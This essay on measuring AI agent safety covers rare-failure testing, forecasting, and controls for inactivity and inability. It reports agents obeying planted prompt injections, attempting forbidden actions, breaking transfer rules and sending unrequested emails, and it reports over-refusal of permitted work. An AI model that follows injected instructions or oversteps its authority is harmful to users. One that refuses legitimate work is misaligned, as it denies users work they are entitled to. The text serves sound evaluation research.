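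Later researchers have built on this approach. *Learning from the Test* (2026) combines the search with reinforcement learning from demonstrations. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) addresses agents that almost never fail. Its method spreads test starts evenly over the possible settings but tests the values most prone to failure first.

### Learning where to test from weaker agents

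Backtracking search finds places where some player could fail, whereas *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) looks for places where a particular agent does fail, even if it rarely fails. One agent in the paper had to keep a simulated human body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A program can't learn to predict failures from so few examples.

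They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. During training, they recorded each starting position, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell. They then trained a neural network on this record to predict the chance of a fall. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many ordinary starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

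The method needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For an agent that drove a simulated car, it needed 5 episodes instead of about 1,000, or 198 times fewer. On the standing task, random testing would have taken 77 hours on average, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If early versions of the warehouse robot hit the oil because they steered badly, and the final version hits it only when its lens is dirty, the network will select the wrong starts to test. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training. This usually beat random testing on the standing task, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts.

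Because a search for failures does not show how common they are, Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often and gives failures from those starts less weight. Suppose 1% of ordinary starts are hard, and a tester draws half of 1,000 test starts from the hard ones. Hard starts are then 50 times as common as usual, so each failure from one counts as 0.02 of a failure. Easy starts are about half as common as usual, so each failure from one counts as 1.98 failures. If 30 of the 500 hard tests fail and none of the easy ones do, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.06%.

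A single failure from an easy start would raise this estimate to about 0.26%, so the estimate is unreliable if the network mistakes dangerous starts for easy ones. In practice, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing, to have a 95% chance of estimating the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three.

### Later results on guided testing

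*FairTest* (2026) describes a successor called INDAGO, which also learns from failures in training and found 50% more failures than the best earlier method. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to Go2, a four-legged robot that failed about once in 2,800 ordinary runs.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the idea to language models. They altered a model's parameters until a rare output became common, then used weights to estimate how often the original model would produce it. For one group of outputs with probabilities below one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They used small models because checking such estimates takes very many samples.

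Guided testing does not always bring such large gains. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five fuzzers, which generate many varied tests to find failures. A crash counted only if a separately trained, reliable policy succeeded from the same start. On two simpler tasks, random testing found more crashes in 12 hours than four of the five fuzzers. In a driving simulator, 6.6% of random tests ended in a crash, compared with 15.2% of the best fuzzer's tests.

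The results differ partly because the agents failed random tests at different rates. If 6.6% of random tests already fail, no method can raise the share of failures more than about 15-fold. Uesato and colleagues' standing agent failed so rarely that a much larger increase was possible. The best fuzzer's crashes in the driving simulator were also less varied, falling into two groups of similar behaviour on average, compared with about six for random testing.

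All these methods cause failures on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, which is a reason to run the tests in a simulator or with a harmless substitute for the danger.

### Forecasting from the tail of a small test

A developer may not know which inputs are dangerous. A language model may answer billions of queries, and the worst of them may be one that no tester has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment will be.

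The method used by Jones and colleagues depends on a model's ability to respond differently each time it receives the same query. A model that refuses a harmful request once might still comply one time in 10,000. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Even if a test produces no harmful responses, these probabilities show which queries came closest to producing one.

The method converts each query's p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating each of those scores to the logarithm of the fraction of test queries that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the highest p to expect in a larger set of queries.

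The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast p is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test that samples one response to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly not produce the behaviour, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces it about one time in ten.

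Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words.

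The forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. People who want harmful answers may break this assumption by adapting their queries to whatever the model refuses. The ten highest scores must also represent the extreme cases well, and they may not if the test lacks an unusual kind of query. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over a million-fold increase.

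A warehouse manager could apply the same reasoning to near misses, using the robot's ten closest approaches in 1,000 trips to forecast how close it will come in 100,000. The forecast would no longer apply if the robot's route changed.

### Recording exposure

A tester can't tell from the setup alone whether a language-model agent came within reach of the danger. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent may read, such as a file. An agent that never opens the file can't follow them.

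Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, planted such attacks in simulated workplaces for finance, consulting and law, each with 115 to 328 files. They recorded whether the attack succeeded and also whether the agent had read the planted instruction.

In one type of attack, a text file contained instructions for the agent to run a harmful script. The attack succeeded equally often against GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, but the log shows a large difference between them.

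| Model | Runs | Runs in which it read the instruction | Successful attacks | Rate per run | Rate per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 11 | 9 | 30% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 29 | 9 | 30% | 31% |

If the two models had the same rate per exposure, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An attacker who got both models to read the file every time might succeed in about 25 of 30 runs against Luna, but still only 9 against Kimi.

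That prediction assumes that Luna's 11 exposures were typical, but Luna may have opened the file mainly on tasks where the attack was most convincing. Luna did far less of its assigned work than Kimi, which may be why it opened the file less often. The calculation also assumes that attacks succeeded only after the model had read the instruction. This may not be exactly true, because Kimi still ran the script in one of 15 runs when the researchers left out the text file.

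Records with no failures should also be judged by the number of exposures. In another type of attack, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had no failures in 30 runs, but Astra had read the planted instruction in only 5 of them and Gemini in 27. The 95% upper limits on their failure rates per exposure are therefore 45% and 11%. Two other types of attack gave better evidence about Astra, which read the planted instructions in 47 of 60 runs and never carried out the attacker's aim. But this resistance did not extend to every related danger. When the user asked Astra to run a script that an attacker had replaced, the attack succeeded in 80% or 100% of runs, depending on the type of script.

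Yang, Bibi and colleagues treat a low exposure rate as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable for predicting harm in the same workspace, since an instruction that the agent never reads does nothing. But the exposure rate can rise if an attacker puts the instruction somewhere the agent is more likely to read it. GPT-5.6 Terra read an instruction in 20% of runs when the researchers put it at the top of an existing file, and in 85% when they put it in a new file with a name that suited the task.

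Putting the instruction in a new file exposed Terra to it more often, but also changed the danger. When the instruction was in the middle of an existing file, Terra read it in 9 of 20 runs and never followed it. When it was in the new file, the attack succeeded in 10 of 17 exposures. Perhaps a separate file with a suitable name looked more like a genuine part of the job. A tester who raises exposure this way may also make the danger harder to recognise, and so can't attribute the whole rise in failures to exposure.

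### Attempts and permission

An agent within reach of a danger may also try to enter it and fail. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, therefore divides the rate at which agents escape their permitted limits into two factors:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits at a given step, and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Suppose one robot drives at a patch of oil on 10% of its approaches, but a kerb stops it nine times out of ten. Another robot drives at a patch with no kerb on 1% of its approaches. Both enter the oil on 1% of approaches, but without the kerb the first would enter it on 10%.

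The two factors can differ greatly in practice. Bouke cites one study in which agents attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, and another in which they attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Counting only successes would make the second group look much more restrained than it was.

Bouke cautions that an agent's attempt rate also depends on its surroundings. A robot that keeps hitting a kerb may give up or look for a gap, so its attempt rate with the kerb in place is only a rough guide to what it would do without one.

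Bouke also reviewed 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only 23 distinguished, even partly, between attempts that the environment blocked and attempts that succeeded. Only 30 reported the number of attempts in a way Bouke could use as a measure of exposure. Bouke uses "exposure" to mean how many attempts the agent gets, not whether the danger is within reach, but a missing count causes a similar problem. Since risk adds up over attempts, an escape rate per run is hard to interpret unless the evaluation states how many attempts each run allowed.

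### From a disposition to the risk in use

Nobody runs a warehouse by releasing robots two metres from a spill, so a critic may object that these tests are unrealistic. But they measure a disposition, which is what the robot does when the oil is within reach. To predict accidents, the manager also needs to know how often that happens:

entries per trip = exposures per trip × entries per exposure

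If the robot comes within reach of the oil on 40 of 1,000 ordinary trips, and it enters the oil on 2% of exposures in staged tests, the expected rate is 0.08% per trip, or 8 entries in 10,000 trips. If a new delivery point takes it past the oil on every trip, the expected number rises to 200. The estimate needs the ordinary trip log to measure how often the robot comes within reach of the oil, and staged tests to measure how often it then enters, because 40 exposures are too few to measure a 2% rate.

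The staged exposures also have to resemble the real ones, or the manager has to correct for the difference. Suppose the robot enters the oil on 0.5% of slow approaches and 15.5% of fast ones. If 90% of real approaches are slow, the overall rate is 2%. A tester who staged only fast approaches would overestimate the danger nearly eightfold. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test start according to how common it is in ordinary use.

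The critic's objection still holds if the staging itself changes the agent's behaviour, for instance because a language model recognises that it is in a test. The manager can check for this by comparing staged exposures with those that arise naturally. Suppose the robot entered the oil on 30% of staged exposures but on none of the 40 natural ones. At a 30% rate, the robot would avoid the oil 40 times in a row less than once in a million times, so the staged trials must differ from ordinary trips in some way that affects its behaviour.

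## Ruling out inactivity and inability

A robot that starts two metres from the oil, with the shelves on the far side, can stay out of the oil in every trial without having learned anything about spills. It may stay where it is, or it may head straight for the oil and get stuck on the way. Running more trials would not reveal either problem, because the robot would pass those too.

### The do-nothing check

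A tester can check whether a safety score rewards inactivity by giving the same test to an agent that does nothing, such as a program that immediately ends every episode or a chatbot that refuses every request. If this agent gets full marks, another agent's high score means little until the tester knows how much that other agent did.

Many safety tests do not rule out inactivity. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, in which an agent that takes no action gets a perfect safety score and a helpfulness score near zero. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and finds that they often measure safety alone.

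A similar check works for tests of judgement. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records it catches. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) that labelling every record unsafe would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

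A tester can rule out inactivity as the cause of safe behaviour by staging a danger that will reach an agent that does nothing, such as oil spreading towards a parked robot. But many dangers, such as deleting the wrong file or overspending, can't be staged this way because they arise only when an agent acts.

### Safe robots that achieve little

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their learning algorithm of the same name with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Ray and colleagues' test environments. They set the limit on safety violations at zero for every algorithm. In one task, a one-legged robot earns reward for running but has to stay below a speed limit. C-TRPO and SB-TRPO both kept the robot below the speed limit in essentially every episode, but C-TRPO's average reward was 4.2, while SB-TRPO's was 860. The robot trained with C-TRPO hardly ran, so it was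 unlikely to exceed the speed limit.

The trade-off was harsher in a task called Point Goal, where a robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards.

| Algorithm | Episodes with no violation | Average reward | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 2.2 |

C-TRPO would rank first on safety alone, but a robot that stayed parked would beat it on both safety and reward. The reward in this task is mostly for getting closer to the goal, so the parked robot would earn about 0. It should also stay safe, since the hazards don't move.

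CPO and C-TRPO have this problem because, whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit, they switch to a recovery mode that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which the agent can move to a second state, where one action is safe and the other is not. The best policy is to enter the second state and choose the safe action. If an agent trained with CPO still sometimes chooses the unsafe action, it never becomes more likely to enter the second state than it was at the start. In the same way, a warehouse robot might learn from its penalties to stay out of the whole aisle instead of steering round the oil, and so not learn how to do its job near a spill.

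### Scoring safety and success on the same run

A joint score gives credit only when an agent completes its task without causing harm, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. Wagner and colleagues use the safe reward in the table, which is the average reward per episode, with any episode that contains a violation counted as 0.

Both outcomes have to come from the same run, as a test by Olieslagers and colleagues shows. They work for Wajo, which makes an AI assistant called Fo, and they compared Fo with other assistants in a simulated world of businesses and people. Some errands contained a trap, such as a user saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they had not approved sending.

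With only basic instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 met the user's goal in 82% of trap runs and did nothing unauthorised in 75%. Based on those two figures alone, it could have done both in anywhere from 57% to 75% of runs. It did both in 66%, compared with 85% for Fo.

A joint score can still mislead. FOCOPS violated the safety rules in two-thirds of its episodes, but it earned so much in the rest that it has the highest safe reward in the table. Setting the reward for unsafe episodes to 0 also helps agents that usually lose points. CPO's safe reward is higher than its average reward because the scoring replaced a negative reward with 0 in each unsafe episode. Testers should therefore report safety and success separately as well as together.

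A joint score also doesn't show what prevented the harm. Fo has guardrails that check each message before it is sent. Olieslagers and colleagues found that, with the guardrails on, Fo still decided to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrails held them until the user had answered. That may satisfy Fo's customers, but a fence around the oil would also protect a robot that had not learned to avoid it. *AgentCanary* (2026) addresses this by giving agents separate scores for preventing harm, recognising the risk and completing the legitimate task.

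A joint score also covers only the harms that someone thought to check for. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that an agent can complete a task while exceeding the authority its user gave it, for instance by using a tool that can access a whole account when the task requires only one folder. A test that doesn't check which tool the agent used will count such a run as a safe success.

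### Security by incompetence

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found many failed attempts at harm when they tested web-browsing agents on copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the forum Reddit. Each agent had a simple task, such as commenting on a post, but the page contained a prompt injection with a different aim, such as deleting the user's project. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the agent had started to follow the attacker, and fixed rules to check whether it had achieved the attacker's goal.

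In its conference abstract, *WASP* uses the term "security by incompetence" for agents that start to follow an attacker's planted instruction but often fail to achieve the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 started to follow the instruction in 86% of 84 cases but achieved the goal in only 17%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 50% and 4%. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini never achieved the attacker's goal, even though the attack diverted it in 54% of cases. It also completed only 30% of its users' own tasks. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that it often clicked on something irrelevant while its written reasoning showed that it was pursuing the attacker's goal.

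Safety that depends on inability can disappear quickly. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the agent always attempts it. If the agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete the task in 11% of attempts. At 98% per step, it will complete the task in 82% of attempts, even though it is no more willing to cause harm than before.

### Results from stronger agents

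In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran similar attacks on agents that operate a whole computer, and later added newer models. They inspected 50 attacks on each agent by hand, though only 46 counted for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent got lost or failed to finish | Agent ignored the instruction | Agent recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
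| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The attacks succeeded equally often against Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, but for Sonnet most of the other attacks failed because it could not find the right page or finish the job. Opus 4.5 had largely overcome those difficulties, and the attacks' success rate rose to 83%. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, but it recognised half of the attacks and carried on with the user's task.

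When the researchers started Sonnet 3.7 on the page with the planted instruction, the attacks succeeded on all 50 tasks. They had chosen these tasks because attacks on them had worked especially often, so the 100% success rate is not typical. But it shows that the agent had little protection once it no longer had to find the page.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let language models control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks that could lead to harm. Some user requests were harmful in themselves, while others were dangerous only in that setting, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high. No model refused any task or asked for confirmation at any setting, so every harmless outcome was a failed attempt. Someone who counted only the harm might have mistaken the low-effort version's failures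 in 28% of tasks for restraint.

Greater capability doesn't always lead to more harm, since it can also help an agent recognise a danger, as it may have done for Opus 4.6. But if an agent has a safe record only because it was unable to cause harm, that record can't be used to predict whether the next version will cause harm or avoid it.

### Matched harmless tasks

A tester can separate inability from restraint by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. *AgentHarm* (2024) does this with multi-step agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the harmful requests and had a harm score of 13.5%. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome refusals, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it still accepted, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions. It was therefore able to do the harmful tasks, and its earlier low score came mainly from refusing.

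The harm score alone cannot show whether an agent refused a harmful task or failed at it, because it measures how much of the task the agent completes. Wang and colleagues subtracted it from 1 to get a safety score. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest, scored highest, but it may have either refused most requests or failed at them. Low ability cannot be the whole explanation for such scores, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on a test of scientific knowledge and still had one of the lower safety scores.

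Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, built 250 pairs of tasks for web agents. In one pair, the agent has to send a shop owner either a blackmail threat or the message "Thank you for the discount!" Their normalised safety score counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the harmless task:

normalised safety = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed) / (pairs with the harmless task completed)

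This removes many tasks the agent could not do, but inability can still affect the score. An agent that randomly succeeds at half of its tasks would fail the harmful task in about half of the counted pairs, and so score 50% without any restraint. Qwen-2-VL refused only 0.7% of harmful tasks but scored 21.5%. Llama-3.2-90B refused about a third as often as GPT-4o but scored slightly higher, at 34.0% against 31.7%. A tester could reduce this problem by running each harmless task several times and counting only the pairs in which the agent succeeds at it every time.

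Harmless tasks also show when an agent refuses too much. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that every defence in its comparison made agents refuse more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of success on harmless tasks and harm avoided, which is zero if either is zero. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0, as does one that completes every task, harmful or not. But an agent that is indifferent to harm and completes half of the harmless tasks and half of the harmful ones scores 0.5, so this measure too can reward unreliability.

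### Counting attempts as well as harm

Tur and colleagues also sorted each response to a harmful task into one of four levels: immediate refusal, refusal after starting, failed attempt and completed harm. Human reviewers found that, of the 150 hand-written tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64%, tried and failed at 30%, and completed 6%. Qwen-2-VL refused fewer than 1%, tried and failed at 77%, and completed 22%. By a measure that counts only completed harm, Qwen avoided harm in 78% of tasks, but in almost all of these it tried and failed.

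Attempts are harder to identify than completed harm, because someone has to judge what the agent was trying to do. The timing of a refusal also matters. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm marks a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point, even after using some of its tools. Most of Claude's refusals in SafeArena came after it had started the task.

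A low attempt rate may also mean that the test was too easy. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, but attacks that adapted to the agent's responses succeeded on 31% to 95%.

### Testing the act when it is permitted

Testers can check ability more directly by letting the agent do the act itself where it is acceptable, because a harmless task only resembles the dangerous one. Olieslagers and colleagues paired each trap with a control in which, for example, the user approved the email and the assistant had to send it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 94% of these controls, so inability probably doesn't explain the cases where it held an email back in a trap. For the warehouse robot, the tester could clean up the oil and order a delivery to that exact spot.

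Combining the results of this test with the agent's record gives four possibilities.

| | Enters the unsafe region | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Can enter** | No restraint on this occasion | Supports a claim of restraint |
| **Cannot enter** | The ability test was wrong, or conditions changed | No evidence of restraint |

Staying out of an unsafe region supports a claim of restraint only if the agent was active, within reach of the region and able to enter it. But a robot that always turns left after the third pillar would meet these conditions without having learned anything about oil.

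The tester should apply the table to each task separately, since an agent may be capable of some harmful acts and not others. Suppose an agent causes no harm in 100 harmful tasks but can complete the harmless versions of only 20. The other 80 provide no evidence of restraint. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate for tasks within its ability is 14%, compared with 3% if all 100 are counted.

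## Moving, removing or disguising the danger

To distinguish a robot that avoids oil from one that always turns left after the third pillar, the tester has to change the oil and keep everything else the same. This comparison, called a counterfactual test, gives the most direct evidence that behaviour depends on the danger, because it estimates d, the difference between how often the robot crosses the patch when it is dry and when it is oily.

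The test also provides a baseline, because the robot's crossings of the dry patch show how often it would enter the oil if it were indifferent to it. The tester therefore doesn't need simulated paths or a task-only robot to estimate the chance rate.

### Four changes to the oil

Suppose a robot can reach the shelves by a short aisle or a long one. There has always been oil in the short aisle, and the robot has always taken the long one. The short aisle is quicker, so the task itself gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

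The tester could first move the oil to the long aisle. If the robot has been avoiding oil, it should switch to the short aisle. If it has memorised the long route, it will drive through the oil.

Next, the tester could remove the oil. A robot that has been avoiding oil should return to the short aisle, while one with a memorised route will keep to the long one. A robot that slipped in the short aisle during training, and learned to avoid the aisle instead of the oil, will also keep to the long one. That robot did learn from the danger, but it would drive through a spill anywhere else.

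A third change keeps the look of oil but removes the harm. The tester paints part of the dry floor in the short aisle to look like a spill. If the robot goes the long way round, it is responding to how the patch looks. If it drives across, it must have another way of detecting oil, such as a sensor that measures how much grip the floor ahead would give. A robot that is still learning may avoid the paint indefinitely, because it never drives on the paint and so never learns that it is harmless.

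The fourth change keeps the harm but changes the appearance, for instance by dyeing the oil the colour of the floor. A robot that relies on appearance will now drive into the oil, while one that measures grip will stay out. The disguise must leave some sign that the robot's sensors can detect, because otherwise the robot will drive in regardless of what it has learned.

| Explanation of the clean record | Oil moved to the long aisle | Oil removed | Harmless patch that looks like oil | Disguised oil |
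|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (it picks an aisle at random) | Either aisle | Either aisle | Either aisle | Either aisle |
| Inactivity | Stays in the bay | Stays in the bay | Stays in the bay | Stays in the bay |
| Memorised route, or inability to enter the short aisle | Long aisle, through the oil | Long aisle | Long aisle | Long aisle |
| Avoids anything that looks like oil | Short aisle | Short aisle | Long aisle | Short aisle, through the oil |
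| Avoids slippery floor | Short aisle | Short aisle | Short aisle | Long aisle |

With disguised oil alone, the tester can't tell whether the robot recognises the oil or has memorised a route, because it would keep to the long aisle in either case. Moving or removing the oil first would show whether the robot is following a memorised route.

### Changing only the danger

Moving the oil can also change how hard the task is. Suppose the first patch forces a detour of 10 metres and the second forces one of 60. A robot that avoids the first and crosses the second may have failed to recognise the second patch, or it may have learned that a penalty is worth taking to save 60 metres. The tester can prevent this confusion by choosing mirror-image positions, so that both detours have the same length and equally tight turns. The tester should also keep the reward for a delivery, the time limit, the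 shelves and the robot's load the same.

Some robots avoid anything unfamiliar. The tester can check for this with a harmless patch that looks nothing like oil, such as a blue mat. A robot that goes round both the mat and the oil may just be avoiding marks on the floor.

Software makes it easier to hold everything else fixed. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two language models the same requests and rules for a simulated bank, and changed only whether the models could make transfers. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it couldn't make transfers, but when it could, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. The experiment varied the models' ability to act rather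 than the danger, but it used the same kind of paired comparison.

Even carefully paired versions of a test can differ in unintended ways. Yu and colleagues also compared a bank that blocked forbidden transfers with one that let them through. A model could not tell the two apart until it had tried a transfer, and the researchers had switched off random sampling, so the first transfer should have been the same at both banks. Yet in the example they give, the model split a $2,000 payment in two at the permissive bank and sent it whole at the strict one. Either something else differed between the two versions or the model's output was not fully repeatable.

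The order of the trials can also mislead. If the tester runs every oily trial in the morning and every dry one in the afternoon, the robot's battery will be lower in the dry trials. A robot that takes the short aisle whenever its battery is low would then seem to avoid oil. Tossing a coin to decide which version of each pair comes first balances such effects on average. One trial can still affect the next, so the tester should also freeze the robot's policy or, when testing a language model, start it afresh for each trial.

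Suppose the tester runs ten pairs of trials, each with its own starting position and load. In seven pairs the robot crosses the patch only when it is dry, in one pair it crosses both times, and in two pairs it never crosses. It crosses in 80% of the dry trials and 10% of the oily ones, so the estimate of d is 0.7. If the oil made no difference, the crossing in each of the seven pairs with a single crossing would have been equally likely to happen in the dry or the oily trial. The chance that all seven would happen in the dry trial is 1 in 128.

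### The coin that moved

The CoinRun experiment is an early model for such tests. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. Every level had a new layout, so agents could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and had to learn to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. After the coin had been moved, they still did both and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a moved coin less often than an invisible one, so they were not completely indifferent to it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misses.

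A little variety in training did not always help so much. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random in a region around that corner during training, the agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

The same design works for a danger, but the tester has to put the oil on the route that the robot takes, or reroute the robot towards the oil. Otherwise, an agent that ignores the moved danger will usually miss it and pass the test, whereas an agent that ignores a moved coin will usually miss it and fail. The equivalent of the invisible coin is an imaginary patch of oil in the new position.

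Moving the danger may also confuse the agent and so lead it to enter the danger. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer does anything sensible. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a policy not shaped by any goal. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led to the goal's old position, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when its starting point moved.

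A robot that drives smoothly round the spot where the oil used to be, then straight through the new patch, has probably learned to avoid a place, not oil. If it bumps into two racks before sliding into the oil, it may have lost its way. The tester can check this by making a harmless change of similar size, such as moving the blue mat. If the robot gets lost then too, its entry into the oil is weak evidence about what it has learned.

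### Cues that usually mark the danger

A robot whose detour follows the oil may still be responding to something else that moves with the oil. For example, if staff put a yellow cone beside every spill, the robot may have learned to avoid cones. A tester who moves the cone along with the oil will not notice this.

CoinRun had a similar ambiguity. In training, the coin lay beside a wall at the right-hand end, so the agent could have learned to run to the wall or just to run right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had relied more on colour than on shape.

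The warehouse tester can separate the cone from the oil by trying all four combinations. Suppose the robot crosses the patch at these rates:

| | With a cone | Without a cone |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil** | 0% | 80% |
| **Dry floor** | 5% | 85% |

The cone lowers this robot's crossing rate by 80 percentage points, and the oil itself lowers it by only 5. A tester who compared only marked oil with unmarked dry floor would combine the two effects and conclude that d is 0.85. If staff mark 95% of spills, the robot will enter 4% of the spills in its path. In a busy week when they mark only half, it will enter 40%.

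Any agent that avoids a danger before touching it has to use some sign of it, so responding to a cue is not in itself a fault. Even a robot that looks for shiny, dark patches is using a sign of oil. The tester needs to know which sign the robot uses and how often that sign will be missing or misleading in practice.

### Apparent risk and permission

For an agent that uses a computer, the wording of a task is often a cue to danger, but it can be misleading. A request to handle malicious software sounds dangerous but may be authorised security work on an isolated machine, while a routine-sounding request may involve sending a report to someone who has no right to see it.

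*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. Each workflow has four versions, which correspond to the four kinds of floor a warehouse robot might meet.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Ordinary work (clean floor) | Harm presented as ordinary work (disguised oil) |
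| **Looks risky** | Legitimate work in alarming language (a harmless patch that looks like oil) | Openly harmful work (visible oil) |

A language model wrote the versions, starting from an openly harmful task. It first disguised the task as routine without changing the harmful action. Then it wrote a lawful version with the same topic, tools and workflow. Finally, it added alarming language to the lawful version without changing what the agent had to do. An automated verifier checked each set of four and sent faulty versions back for revision.

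The agent under test sees its instructions, its tools and the files or records it is working with, but is not told which version it has received. It may find out only partway through who owns a file or where a message will go. A simulator produces the results of its actions. The whole run then receives two automated scores, one for whether the agent handled the task properly and one for whether its actions were safe.

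The test contains 4,000 tasks in 1,000 sets, and about half the sets concern cybercrime. Yang and colleagues ran it on 14 models and three agent programs that add their own instructions and controls to a model. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Safe on forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
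| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 had a near-perfect safety score but failed to complete more than two-thirds of the permitted tasks that looked risky. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on safety, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent recognises forbidden actions. In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common failure on a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task safely but fail the permitted one. Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely by making agents more cautious in general.

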